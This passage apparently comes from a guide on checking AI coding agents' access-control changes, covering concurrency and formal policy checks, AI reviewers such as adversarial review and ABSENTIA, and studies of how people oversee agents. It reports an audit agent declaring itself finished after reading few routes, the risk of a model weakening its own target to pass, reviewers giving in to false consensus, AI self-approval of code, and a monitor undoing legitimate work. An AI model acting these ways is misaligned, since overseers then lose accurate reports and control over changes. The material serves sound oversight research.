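An agent can propose faults that a fixed list would miss. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026) compares faults written by a language model with rule-based ones in OpenStack, software for running cloud services. The model could use the surrounding code to create more complex faults, such as a change to how the program handles an error. But it sometimes changed several things at once or replaced too much of the original code, which makes a failure harder to explain. Testers should ask the agent for one fault at a time, save the exact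 change, and run the test on a separate copy of the system.

### Concurrency testing

Concurrency tests look for failures that depend on the order in which overlapping operations take their steps. Their input is two or more operations and a property that must hold in every order. If one operation has m steps and the other has n, the number of possible orders is:

```
C(m + n, m)
```

The steps of two operations with three steps each can interleave in 20 different orders. With ten steps each, there are 184,756. The simplest way to look for a bad order is a stress test, which runs the operations together many times. *REINS* (2026) explains that stress tests struggle to expose rare failures, and that controlled concurrency testing instead controls which part of the program runs next. A tester can then try a particular order and repeat it exactly.

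Some failures happen often enough for a stress test to catch them. Shukla and colleagues had two to five users add files to the same branch of a source-control application at once. With just two users, the application lost a change after reporting that it had saved it. The requirements implied the property being tested, that every accepted change must appear in the history. The method that used only the code also tested for timing problems, but only where comments said the code was protected against them, and this application had no such comments.

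Testing Omar's interrupted download requires more control over timing, so the tester pauses the service just after the permission check while an administrator removes his access. No download should start after a confirmed removal, so the test fails if the service confirms the removal and then starts the download. If the service locks the permission record, the removal will wait, and the test needs to accept that too.

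Tools that only look for data races, in which two operations touch the same data without coordination, may not be enough. *An End-to-End Approach for Fixing Concurrency Bugs via SHB-Based Context Extractor* (2026) reports that most data races are harmless, while many real concurrency bugs are atomicity violations, in which something interrupts a group of steps that should happen together. Omar's download is an atomicity violation, even if each database operation is safe on its own.

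Trying every order can rule out failures among the operations and pause points that the tester controls, but not failures caused by a delay in an outside network or a step the tester didn't know about. *ConCovUp* (2026) reports that general agents, including Claude Code, write weak concurrent tests unless they have specialised tools. A reviewer should therefore ask exactly where the agent paused each operation, because a test that only starts two requests together may never reach the timing that causes a failure.

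### Formal checking of authorisation rules

Formal checking uses logic to examine every possible request in a defined model, without running each one as a test. It works best if the access rules are separate from the rest of the code and written in a language with an exact meaning, such as Cedar. In Cedar, a request consists of a person or program, an action, an object and some context, such as the time. The system permits the request if at least one rule allows it and no rule forbids it.

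*AutoCedar* (2026) describes a tool that translates Cedar policies into logical formulas. A solver can then decide whether one policy permits anything that another does not. In the document service, the team could write the agent's policy and a broad safety requirement as two sets of requests:

```
P = requests that the agent's policy permits
R = requests to create a link in which the user's company owns the document,
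    plus all requests for other actions

check that every request in P is also in R
```

If the check fails, some request lets a person create a link to another company's document. For example, Omar, a guest from the garage, might be able to share the bakery's agreement. If the check succeeds, no combination of users, documents and context in the model can violate this requirement. A test matrix can't establish that for companies or relationships it leaves out. However, a policy that refuses every request also passes, so the team should check a second requirement that lists what people must be able to do.

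People still have to review the requirement. AutoCedar derives the target from reviewed material and locks it before the language model writes the policy, so the model can't weaken the target to make its policy pass. The expected results in a test matrix need the same protection.

The proof covers only the policy, so it doesn't show that every download route checks the policy or that the service supplies current facts. Even a correct policy can let Omar download after he loses access if a cache still lists him as having it. The software that carries out the policy can also contain mistakes. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) explains that Cedar's designers verified its rules in a mathematical model, then used random tests to compare that model with the program that makes the decisions. A team using Cedar still relies on that program, and needs ordinary tests of the connection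 between it and the service.

### Choosing a method by type of failure

The choice should depend on what could go wrong, because more of the same kind of testing may never reach the failure.

| Possible failure | Method to start with | Example in the document service |
|---|---|---|
| A condition is missing or reversed | A negative test for each condition, checked by mutation testing | Guests can create links |
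| The policy permits an unexpected combination | Formal checking if the policy is separate from the code; otherwise a full matrix | Someone from an unlisted kind of company gets access |
| The result depends on earlier actions | Property-based testing with sequences | A cached permission survives revocation |
| Strange data breaks the program | Fuzzing | A malformed upload crashes the preview page |
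| Another component fails or replies late | Fault injection | The permission database becomes unavailable |
| Two operations overlap | Concurrency testing with controlled pauses | Omar loses access as his download starts |

A team doesn't need all six for every change. For the invoice page, a few negative tests and a quick mutation testing run may be enough, provided the page has no cache and checks ownership on every request. The shareable links have expiry dates, revocation and downloads, so they also need sequence tests and at least one controlled timing test. Formal checking is easier to justify when many features share a policy, since the team can recheck the policy after every change.

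Failures that look obscure don't always need elaborate tests. The pending follow request took one unusual history to reproduce, and the lost change took two users. In both cases, the tester needed a clear statement of what must always be true. A short sequence test is a sensible next step for a team that already has a matrix, because the team can later reuse the same property in the fault-injection and timing tests.

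## AI systems as reviewers of plans and code

Tests can only check rules that somebody has thought of, but an AI reviewer can read a whole plan or change and look for rules that everyone forgot. The value of its verdict depends largely on what it gets to read and whether it would make the same mistakes as the agent that wrote the code.

### How an AI review works

In a typical AI review, a language model starts a fresh session with the original request, the plan or diff, and instructions on what to look for. Many reviewers can also open other files and run commands. Copilot's reviewer, for example, uses shell tools to validate the code it reviews, according to GitHub's *Auto-resolution and analysis updates in Copilot code review* (2026). With only the diff for the invoice page, a reviewer can't check whether an older function already verifies ownership, and without the approved rule it can't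 determine whether sales staff should be refused.

The team also has to decide whether to show the reviewer the coding agent's reasoning. If the agent wrote that "the existing login check already protects invoice pages", the reviewer can check that claim. But a confident explanation may lead the reviewer to accept the agent's mistake. *Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026) tests several methods, including MARS, in which each reviewer must work out what a correct solution would do before reading the agent's version.

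AI reviewers miss real problems and report ones that don't exist, so their findings then need checking. A second model can challenge them, or a person can try to reproduce the problem. The coding agent may make the final decision and edit its own work in response, or a person may decide. Some products now let an AI system approve the change.

### A reviewer, a critic and two rounds of review

Qiu and Gill's method, which they call adversarial review, uses three agents. The main agent writes the plan or code, and only it may edit them. A reviewer lists the flaws. A critic with the same material then checks whether each flaw is real and whether the reviewer missed any. The reviewer and critic exchange comments until they agree, and only then does the main agent make its edits. The review then starts again on the new version. The process ends when the reviewer finds no flaws on its first attempt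 and the critic immediately agrees, or when it reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

If the work includes a plan, the whole process runs twice, first on the plan and then on the finished code. The plan must give the cause of the problem, the proposed fix, the rejected alternatives, the risks and the files to change. The agent may not write code until the reviewer and critic accept the plan. They have no memory of the main agent's session, so they see the reasoning in the plan but not the conversation behind it.

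The researchers first compared methods on 105 short programming problems, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every role. This test had no plan review.

| Method | Problems solved | Hard problems solved, out of 57 |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 77% | 35 |
| The agent criticises its own code | 77% | 35 |
| One reviewer | 77% | 36 |
| Two separate reviewers | 75% | 34 |
| MARS (three reviewers, and a fourth agent that weighs their reports) | 82% | 39 |
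| Adversarial review | 87% | 43 |

Review by the same model made no difference until the reviewing agents had more structure. However, the main agent could edit its code only once with one or two reviewers, while the two best methods allowed further rounds, so some of their advantage may come from the extra attempts.

In another test, the agents reviewed 100 real pull requests, and a different model compared their comments with those of human reviewers. The comparison produced an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the agents miss a human comment or add one that matches none. Adversarial review came last with 0.457, behind a single reviewer with 0.495. In one case, the critic raised a real bug, the reviewer dismissed it without citing any code, and the critic gave in. Qiu and Gill call this false consensus. The result then looks as though two agents checked the code and found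 it sound.

The researchers then required the critic to either cite code that contradicts a finding or label its objection as a concern it can't yet support. The reviewer had to answer such a concern with code that confirms or refutes the bug. This raised the score to 0.533, the best of the methods tested, though they designed the change after studying failures on the same benchmark.

Only the last test included plan review. Claude Code tried to fix 500 real issues in open-source Python projects and succeeded on 71.6% without review, 72.6% with MARS and 75.2% with adversarial review. Adversarial review used about 4.5 times as many tokens (the units of text that determine a model's cost) as no review. In the charting library Matplotlib, the reviewer accepted a fix that treated only the symptom, but the critic flagged the problem and the agent then fixed the cause.

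Plan review caused an agent to fail a task in the astronomy library Astropy that it had solved in 24 lines without review. The task was to add one option to a function that writes tables. During plan review, the reviewer asked what would happen if a user called a separate function for reading tables, and the critic didn't reject the question as out of scope. The agent then built the extra feature, removed an existing setting, and failed the tests. A team that uses AI to review security-sensitive plans should have the critic check each suggestion against the original request, especially any that would give users a new way to reach data.

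### ABSENTIA: inferring the rule behind each route

Those tests covered ordinary bugs. *ABSENTIA*, from October 2026, describes a tool for finding access-control flaws in the source code of web applications. It works in three main steps:

1. AI agents work out how the application declares its routes (the addresses it responds to). The tool then searches for those patterns and builds a map that links each route to the code behind it, including any access checks and database queries.
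2. An agent takes one route at a time and infers what must always be true there, such as "only the company that owns an invoice may download it".
3. The agent finds the code that should enforce this, then tries to describe a request that the application would accept although the rule forbids it. If it succeeds, it reports a flaw.

For the unsafe invoice page, the report would describe Maria's request for the garage's invoice. The tool reads the code but doesn't send the request, so a person still has to confirm the flaw.

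The researchers tested it on 30 access-control flaws publicly disclosed in 2025 or later, in 25 open-source applications. They ran each tool on the vulnerable version and on the version that fixed the flaw. A tool that flagged every route would find all 30 flaws, but it would still report them after the fix.

| Tool | Flaws found | Found, and no longer reported after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 0 | 0 |
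| Semgrep | 0 | 0 |
| An AI agent told to audit the whole application | 3 | 3 |
| ABSENTIA, with the same AI model | 19 | 17 |

CodeQL and Semgrep look for patterns that experts wrote in advance, which can't capture each application's own access rules. The plain agent stopped early, using an average of 59 of its 200 turns and declaring itself finished in 24 of the 30 runs. Having agents examine every route separately raised the number of flaws found from 3 to 18. A reviewer who gets a clean report from an AI audit should therefore ask which routes the agent read.

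Requiring a stated rule and a forbidden request barely changed the number of flaws the tool found, but cut the average number of reports per application from 119 to 77. Many of the remaining reports were wrong or unsupported. Another AI model confirmed 51% of a sample, and a security researcher confirmed 42% of a smaller one. At those rates, someone would have to read and dismiss around 40 reports per application.

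A single pull request should produce less work, because the tool can keep earlier verdicts for routes that the change doesn't affect. But for the typical change in the study, the tool could keep only 37% of its earlier verdicts, and in eight of the 30 cases it could keep none, because the change touched a file that most routes relied on. Changing `can_view` in the document service would probably have the same effect.

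Of the 11 flaws that ABSENTIA missed, three were on routes missing from its map. For the other eight, an agent read the route but didn't report the flaw. The tool also has to guess the rule from the code, but a team that has already approved a rule can avoid the guesswork by giving the reviewer that rule.

### How GitHub Security Lab checks its findings

GitHub Security Lab also divides an audit into narrow tasks. According to GitHub's *How to scan for vulnerabilities*, a model first splits a project into components and records how outsiders can reach each one and what its users should be able to do. It then suggests likely kinds of vulnerability without investigating them. In a fresh session, a model checks each suggestion against the code. It must cite files and line numbers and describe a realistic attack, but its instructions state that finding nothing is acceptable.

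On 40 projects, mostly web applications with many users, the models suggested 1,003 possible problems and then classified 139 as real vulnerabilities. Removing duplicates left 91, which researchers checked by hand. They rejected 20 as false alarms and 52 as too minor to report. The remaining 19 were all serious. Access control was the largest category, with 38 of the 139.

One of the flaws the Lab found was in Outline, a document-sharing program. A user who could edit a document could also give administrator rights over it to any group, including one they belonged to. The code checked for permission to update the document when it should have checked for permission to manage its users. The agent's plan for shareable links had a similar flaw because it let Omar share any document he could view.

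According to GitHub, the model made up none of the 20 false alarms. Many depended on facts outside the code, such as protections built into web browsers, and in some the model had overlooked one of several layers of login checks. A human auditor could easily overlook such a layer too.

A researcher validates every report before sending it, and each report includes a working demonstration of the attack. In *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits*, an interview by Zorz (2026), the Lab's Peter Stöckli says maintainers fix 95% of what the team reports, and he credits these practices and the team's help with repairs. That figure reflects the combined work of models and people, so it doesn't show how accurate the models are alone.

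People can't check findings as fast as models produce them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company's models had found more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities in six months, and that people had reviewed about 6,000 of them. Projects can now join Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* to receive the models' reports without human review. These projects get warnings sooner, but their maintainers have to identify the false alarms themselves.

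### What AI reviewers can do in a pull request

GitHub's coding agent scans its own code with CodeQL, looks for exposed secrets, tries to fix what it finds and reports this in the pull request, according to *GitHub scans the code your pull request never touched* (Pogorelec, 2026). A separate AI scan looks for flaws in business logic. CodeQL scored zero out of 30 in the ABSENTIA test, which is a good reason not to treat a clean CodeQL scan as evidence that ownership checks are in place.

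Copilot can also approve changes, a feature GitHub introduced on 1 September as a public preview that is off by default (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). Every Copilot review now includes an assessment of whether the change is ready, which doesn't count towards merging. If an administrator turns approvals on, Copilot can also submit an approval that counts towards the number the repository requires, according to GitHub's wording as quoted in Cornelißen's *Copilot darf jetzt Pull Requests freigeben* (2026). Copilot can review pull requests written by GitHub's own coding agent, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review* (August 2026). A team should therefore check whether its settings would let Copilot approve code that Copilot wrote.

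Anthropic's equivalent, Claude Ship, has three parts, according to *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (Pogorelec, 2026). Code Review comments on pull requests, PR Steward fixes problems but can't approve or merge, and Claude Approvals applies a policy the team writes. The policy is a file in the repository that sets how many people must approve a change to each part of the code, and where Claude may approve. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* confirms that Claude's approval can be the one GitHub requires before a merge.

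The same documentation lists ways in which a change can merge without the review a team might expect:

- The author can count as one of the required people. If the policy asks for one person, nobody else has to look.
- If the policy asks for no people, a change written by a bot can merge without anyone having seen it.
- A rule that lets Claude approve doesn't start a code review by itself, so Claude can approve a change that nothing has reviewed.
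- The approval check blocks a merge only if the team also makes it a required check in GitHub.

For the document service, the policy should require approval from someone other than the author for changes to `can_view`, the download route and the policy file itself. Claude Approvals reads the policy from the main branch, so a pull request can't loosen the rules for its own merge, but it could loosen them for later pull requests. Anthropic recommends that most customers start in a mode that only shows what the policy would decide.

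Human reviewers may also see less of the disagreement between agents. *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) reports that on the Claude Code team, an agent often updates a pull request in response to a reviewer's finding before the author returns. Copilot marks its own comments as resolved when a later change addresses them. This saves time on spelling mistakes and failed builds. If a comment concerns who may open a document, a person should read it and check the fix, even if an agent has already resolved it.

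Anthropic reports that merged pull requests on the Claude Code team more than doubled between June and September, while the share that the team later reversed fell by more than 40%. This is encouraging, but the team also used other reviews, and a change with a missing ownership check may stay in place for years because nobody notices the flaw. Anthropic itself advises that Claude Code's security reviews should "complement, not replace" manual code review.

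### Does a second model provide independent evidence?

Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of flaws. If their mistakes are independent, only 4% of flaws will get past both. If they miss the same flaws, the second reviewer catches nothing new, though its approval still looks like confirmation.

*ABSENTIA* includes a small comparison of two models. The tool had mapped the right route for 27 of the 30 flaws, and the researchers had both models read those routes. MiniMax-2.5 found 19 of the 27 flaws, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5 found 22. Sonnet found 18 of the 19 flaws that MiniMax had found (about 95%), but only four of the eight that MiniMax had missed.

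```
missed by both, if unrelated:   27 × (8/27) × (5/27) ≈ 1.5
missed by both, in the test:    4
```

A second model was useful because it found half of the flaws the first one missed. But the two missed the same flaws much more often than unrelated reviewers would, probably because some flaws are hard for any model to detect. Sonnet also found none of the three routes missing from the map. These figures are rough because there were only 27 flaws, and repeated runs of one model can differ by at least as much as the two models' totals did.

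Running the same model again can help too. GitHub has seen a second audit of the same code produce entirely different results, and suggests using a different model for the second run. ABSENTIA's results varied less. In five runs on each of eight smaller applications, it found four of the flaws every time, missed two every time, and found the other two only in some runs.

The coding agent and its reviewer may also miss the same flaws if they run on the same model. In the experiment on programming problems, an agent that criticised its own code solved no more problems than an agent that didn't. Qiu and Gill attribute this to the author and critic making the same mistakes. Deng and colleagues likewise found that asking an agent to review its own changes barely reduced how many flaws returned. But adversarial review also used a single model and did much better, so the reviewer's instructions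 seem to matter as well as the choice of model.

Changing the model or the instructions won't give AI reviewers a fact that is missing from their material, such as the salesperson's unwritten promise to the garage. Three different models could all approve the shareable links because they had read the same incomplete material. The team can ask each AI reviewer to list the facts it had to assume, then send that list to the people who would know.

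### Reviewing code is not the same as reviewing plans

Most of the evidence comes from finished code, where a critic can cite the line that disproves a finding and a researcher can carry out the attack. A plan for a new feature gives a reviewer less to verify. If it doesn't mention an ownership check, the agent may have forgotten the check or thought it too obvious to write down.

| Evaluation | What the AI reviewed | Did it measure finding security flaws? |
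|---|---|---|
| Qiu and Gill, programming problems | Code | No |
| Qiu and Gill, pull requests | Code changes | Not separately |
| Qiu and Gill, open-source issues | Plans, then code | No |
| ABSENTIA | Existing applications | Yes |
| GitHub Security Lab | Existing applications | Yes, but not how many it missed |

None of these evaluations measured how many security flaws an AI reviewer finds in a coding agent's plan. The evaluation on open-source issues comes closest to testing plan review, but the researchers reported only the combined effect of reviewing the plan and the code. The most relevant security result is still Adamov and colleagues' test of threat-modelling tools, but those tools read diagrams and descriptions, not a coding agent's plans.

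A team can run a small test of its AI reviewer by borrowing ABSENTIA's comparison of vulnerable and fixed versions. It could take ten old plans that led to access-control bugs and write a corrected version of each. The reviewer would read all 20 in separate sessions, with no labels showing which were corrected. The team would count a flaw as found only if the reviewer reported it in the original plan and not in the corrected one.

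## How developers and maintainers review agents' work in practice

A person often makes the final decision, even when an AI system has reviewed the plan or change. Researchers know much more about how people review finished code than about how they review plans, because few plans reach a public repository.

### The plans that developers save

In May 2026, Abubakar, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues searched 36,710 GitHub projects for plans written for Claude Code, Cursor or Gemini (*An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans*, 2026). They looked in folders named after each tool, such as `.cursor/plans`, and found 85 plans in ten projects. One Salesforce project held 66 of them. A single developer had saved 67 of the 85 plans, 64 in that project and three in another Salesforce project, so the study largely describes one person's habits.

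The 85 plans averaged 178 lines. Of these, 54 had a section on implementation steps, 46 listed the files or places to change, and 40 had a section on testing. Only 21 had a section on design decisions and constraints, where a reviewer might hope to find an access rule. Abubakar and colleagues suggest that a plan is probably underspecified if it lacks steps, locations or tests. This is a quick first check, but the agent's original plan for shareable links had all three and was still mostly unsafe.

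Developers changed only seven of the 85 plans after first saving them to the project. They may have reviewed and corrected some of the other 78 before saving them, but the project's history wouldn't show those corrections. The records also don't show whether an agent ever used a given plan.

None of the 85 plans had security as its main purpose, but this is weak evidence about whether developers plan security work. The researchers labeled each plan with one main purpose, using categories from a 2014 guide to software engineering that has no separate area for security. They might therefore have filed a plan to repair an access check under maintenance. A plan for a new feature can also contain access rules without being mainly about security. The search missed plans in other folders and on developers' own computers, and a team has good reason not to publish a plan that describes an unfixed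 flaw.

### From approved plan to merged code at Atlassian

Older figures from inside a company show what happened after people approved plans. In 2024, Atlassian, which makes software for managing projects, let its engineers try a tool called HULA. It drafted a plan from a task description, waited for an engineer to approve the plan, and then wrote the code. The engineer could edit the plan, change the list of files or ask for a new version. Takerngsaksiri, Pasuksmit and colleagues (2024), in *Human-In-the-Loop Software Development Agents*, counted how many tasks reached each stage:

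| Stage | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| Engineers gave HULA a task | 663 |
| HULA produced a plan | 527 |
| An engineer approved the plan | 433 |
| HULA produced code | 376 |
| An engineer opened a pull request | 95 |
| The team merged it | 56 |

Engineers approved 82% of HULA's plans, but they opened pull requests for only 25% of the tasks for which it wrote code. Only 41% of survey participants agreed that the plans accurately matched the task. Many engineers probably approved a plan to see what HULA would produce, since they could still discard the code. That is reasonable when a bad result does no harm, but it is riskier with a current agent, because approving a plan may also let the agent run commands without asking.

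Atlassian's *Introducing HULA* later put the number of merged HULA pull requests at about 900. HULA relied on 2024 models, so its figures are weak evidence of the quality of plans today. Approval rates are also a poor measure of plan quality. Anthropic recently reported a 61% approval rate for Claude Code plans, which is lower than HULA's, although models have improved a great deal since 2024. Users may now expect more from a plan, or reject one because they have changed their minds about the feature.

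### Careful with code, quick to approve actions

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers who regularly used agents, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers set limits before the agent started, planned with it, watched it work and reviewed the result. They wanted this oversight to be efficient rather than perfect. To save time, some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Similarly, some developers in the Waypoint interviews skimmed plans because they expected to inspect the result later.

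*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a larger survey, examined whether people who read code carefully are equally careful about what the agent does while writing it. In August and September 2026, the survey asked 203 users of coding agents how often they approved seven kinds of action without close review, including reading secrets, running destructive commands and changing production settings.

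| Group | Often approved at least one kind of action without close review |
|---|---|
| Carefully reviewed most or all agent-written code | 61% (64 of 105) |
| Reviewed less of the code carefully | 67% (65 of 97) |
| Knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents | 70% (103 of 147) |
| Knew of none | 43% (20 of 46) |

The difference between 61% and 67% was not statistically significant, and the survey was too small to rule out a real difference in either direction. Careful code reviewers might have less than half the odds of approving actions this way, or odds about 40% higher. But most of them do let some actions through. If one of those actions is a test command that connects to the live database, reading the diff afterwards won't reveal it.

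How closely developers reviewed agents' actions depended somewhat on the kind of action. Only 21% often let agents read secrets or other sensitive files without close review, while 36% often let them access the internet and outside services that way. Developers who inspected diffs were also more careful about four of the riskier kinds of action, including destructive commands and access to customer data. Inspecting diffs may encourage people to look closely at actions too, or cautious people may do both.

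The result for people who knew of incidents is more surprising, since one might expect them to take more care. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. A single survey can't show whether the knowledge or the inattention came first, so the result doesn't mean that learning about incidents makes people careless. Some may have learned about the risks because they approved something they shouldn't have. Others may pay less attention to prompts because they watch the agent's output and interrupt when necessary, as 57% of all respondents said they did. Still, the survey gives managers little reason to expect a talk about past incidents to be enough to make people read prompts.

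Developers who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported more unreviewed approvals for six of the seven kinds of action. Developers who gave agents more freedom tended to approve more actions without close review, and they were no more likely to use other safeguards. For security and compliance work, 39% of respondents gave agents a high degree of freedom.

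### When developers want the agent to stop

In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of respondents wanted agents to stop and ask before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted this when instructions were ambiguous. Respondents who had stepped in because an agent changed more than they requested were more likely than others to want a check-in when the agent departed from its plan (59% against 34%).

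These answers suggest what to add to a plan. For the document service, the plan could tell the agent to stop before it edits `can_view`, and to ask when the approved rule doesn't cover a case, such as a guest whose company has closed its account. Such questions are easier for the developer to answer well than a request to run an unfamiliar command, because the developer knows more about the business than the agent does. In the survey, people stepped in more often because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%) than because it was about to run a risky command (34%).

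A check-in helps only if someone reads it, and the same developers described heavy demands on their attention. Sixty-nine percent agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agent-written code. Half said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Only 20% reported logging or auditing agents' actions, so many might struggle to find out later what an approved command had done.

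The survey has several weaknesses. The researchers recruited people mainly through LinkedIn and the survey platform Prolific, and 64% of respondents lived in the United States. They discarded 380 of 583 submissions, many because respondents finished suspiciously fast. This probably removed some honest answers and may have left some fraudulent ones. The main results were in the same direction in both recruitment groups, which is reassuring.

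The answers also describe what people remember doing. The researchers didn't ask which actions people had approved in advance through their settings. Approving a familiar, harmless command without studying it is also often sensible. Still, the results agree with Anthropic's experiment, which measured behaviour directly and found that paid testers let most dangerous commands through.

### How maintainers treat security-related pull requests

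In *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that agents had written for popular GitHub projects between late 2024 and the third quarter of 2025. They searched the titles and descriptions for words such as "authentication" and "vulnerability", then read the matches. They found 1,293 pull requests, about 4% of the total, whose main aim was to improve security.

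| Agent | Security pull requests merged | Other pull requests merged | Median time to close a security pull request |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 86.6% | 85.8% | 4 minutes |
| Cursor | 76.5% | 74.5% | 1.1 hours |
| Claude Code | 58.6% | 73.6% | 5.1 hours |
| Devin | 52.1% | 55.8% | 23.8 hours |
| Copilot | 49.6% | 55.5% | 18.3 hours |

The percentages cover only closed pull requests, and Claude Code's are based on only 67 security cases. The table doesn't rank the agents by how secure their code was, because people use them differently. Copilot usually starts from an issue a maintainer has assigned to it and opens a pull request itself, so any corrections happen in public. Developers run Codex, Cursor and Claude Code directly and may fix or discard the work before anyone else sees it.

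Four minutes is very little time for a maintainer to notice a security change, read it and decide. Many developers who used Codex were probably merging work they had requested themselves and perhaps already read. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reports similar evidence. Of 364 merged pull requests by agents, 288 (79%) showed no sign that a reviewer had requested or made corrections. Only one of 167 Codex pull requests showed such a sign, compared with 29 of 49 for Copilot. A pull request without comments may have had a careful reader or none at all, and the public record doesn't show which.

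### Are maintainers harder on agents' security work?

Across all agents, maintainers merged 61.5% of the security pull requests and 77.3% of the others. The security pull requests took a median of 3.9 hours to close, compared with about seven minutes for the others, and drew more than twice as many comments. Siddiq and colleagues also examined 634 security pull requests that people had written for some of the same projects. Maintainers merged 79.2% of those, compared with 83.5% of people's other pull requests. The gap was 15.8 percentage points for agents and 4.3 for people, and the researchers conclude that reviewers give extra scrutiny to agents' security-related changes.

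The table suggests a simpler explanation for most of the difference. Codex had the highest merge rate, and it wrote about two thirds of all the pull requests but only about a fifth of the security ones. Codex therefore raises the merge rate for ordinary changes much more than the rate for security changes. Weighting each agent's gap by the number of security pull requests it wrote gives an average gap of only about 4 points, close to the figure for people.

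Closing times don't clearly show that agents' pull requests get extra scrutiny. Security pull requests from people took a median of seven hours to close, compared with 3.9 hours for those from agents. Maintainers accepted fewer security changes from agents than from people, but the researchers didn't match the changes by size or difficulty, and a developer may drop an agent's pull request simply because it took so little effort to make.

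The length of a pull request's description was more strongly associated with rejection than the subject of the change was. When the description had no more than 69 words, maintainers merged about 86% of security changes and 84% of others. With longer descriptions, they merged 53.4% of security changes and 60.2% of others. Rejected security pull requests also had longer titles and changed more lines, an average of 2,720 compared with 1,873 for merged ones. But description length partly reflects the agent's style. The median description of a security change was 42 words for Codex and 421 for Claude Code, so some of the apparent effect of length may be a difference between agents.

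These signals don't reliably predict rejection. The researchers' most accurate model was right 71% of the time, while always guessing "merged" would have been right about 62% of the time. Words such as "password" in the title made little difference. A team could still ask agents for small, clearly described changes because they are easier to read, as long as nobody treats a small diff as a sign of safety.

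A merge shows that a maintainer accepted the change, but the researchers did not test whether the merged code was secure. The agents they studied are also about a year or more behind today's.

The study's selection method is a bigger problem for judging how well reviewers protect security boundaries. A pull request titled "Let customers download old invoices" contains none of the keywords and aims to add a feature, so the study would have counted it among the ordinary changes, which typically closed within minutes, even if it exposed every invoice on the site.

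### Do reviewers become less careful with experience?

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) used the same collection of pull requests to study whether people change as they review more agent-written code. It followed 400 reviewers through 11,429 reviews over about seven months and divided each person's reviews into an early and a late period. Each reviewer had reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents.

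Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the early period to 36.8% in the late one. These figures are low because a review that only leaves comments doesn't count as an approval, and one pull request can receive several reviews before someone merges it. The change looks larger between the first and last tenth of people's reviews:

| Measure | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
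| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on particular lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

Not everyone followed this pattern. About half of the reviewers (52%) approved more often in the late period, and 28% approved less often.

Yu and colleagues think habituation best explains the results. In their account, reviewers who see many acceptable changes begin to expect the next one to be fine and inspect it less. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to have the largest drops in comments. The researchers argue that if reviewers had only gained well-founded trust in the agents, they would have approved more changes but kept inspecting them as closely.

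Comments show how many problems a reviewer raised, not how closely the reviewer read the code, which weakens this argument. If the code improved, even a very careful reviewer would approve more of it and raise fewer problems. The companies behind the main agents in the study all updated them during 2025, and the researchers did not measure code quality.

Some of their checks count against other explanations. The typical pull request did not get smaller, so reviewers weren't simply getting easier work. In the same projects, approval of human-written pull requests fell while approval of agents' work rose, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything. But approval rates would also diverge this way if the agents had improved.

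The best evidence against that explanation is that a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the calendar date did. If better agents were the whole cause, the date should have mattered more. But experience and date are hard to separate over a few months because they increase together. Experience could also improve the code, since a developer who has worked with an agent for months may give it clearer tasks and then have good reason to approve the results.

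A heavier workload may also have contributed, since reviewers with less time might comment less. The median time from opening a pull request to a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which suggests that work was piling up. However, there was no clear link between how long a pull request had waited and whether the reviewer approved it.

In Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts, testers caught fewer planted commands as a session went on. Every planted command was clearly dangerous, so better code quality can't explain the decline. This makes some habituation among code reviewers more plausible, though clicking through prompts for an afternoon differs from reading code over several months. Reviewers probably become somewhat less careful, but the pull-request data can't show how much of the rise in approvals this explains.

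A team can test its reviewers by planting a flaw. Someone could remove the ownership check from a copy of the invoice page, submit the change to a test branch that nobody can merge into the product, and see whether the reviewer notices. Repeating this a few months later with a similar flaw would show whether the reviewer has become less attentive. Reviewers should know that these tests happen, but not when. Yu and colleagues also suggest rotating reviewers and giving a second look to changes approved during a long run of approvals. Both take little enough effort to try without waiting for better evidence.

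### When reading all the code is unrealistic

The operator of the healthcare platform that Ferris and Bonilla studied could never realistically read all the code. She could judge a page by trying it on staging, but for what she couldn't see, such as whether a backup would work, she relied on automated checks and separate agents that reviewed the code.

She was wary of those checks, telling the researchers, "I don't trust a test just because it passes." Her workflow included deliberately recreating particular failures to confirm that the relevant tests caught them, much like mutation testing. For difficult decisions, she asked models from several companies the same question without letting them see one another's answers.

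The checks still misled her in several ways:

- Some backup monitors confirmed that steps in the backup process had happened, without establishing that a usable backup existed.
- An audit stopped running, and nothing reported a failure.
- A report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that returned a result, so missing checks disappeared from the total.
- A monitor mistook legitimate long-running work for a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the platform.

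The document service could have the same problems. Suppose a nightly program checks that links created by former employees no longer work. If it crashes after testing 40 of 200 links and reports only on those 40, the report could show a perfect score. The report should include the number of links the program was supposed to test, and a missing result should count as a failure.

A monitor that detects that Omar can't open the car park agreement might try to fix the error by restoring access that an administrator has just removed. It would be safer for the monitor to raise an alarm and leave any permission changes to a person.

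Ferris and Bonilla compared the platform's checks with public lists of security risks and with US health-privacy rules. Nobody had consulted these lists or rules when creating the checks, yet the checks covered 69 of the 84 items. That is broad coverage for checks that came mostly from past failures, but it doesn't show that each check worked or that the platform was secure. The study also covers only one case, and the operator who described the workflow had helped create it. The researchers compared her account with project records, including incident records, where they could.

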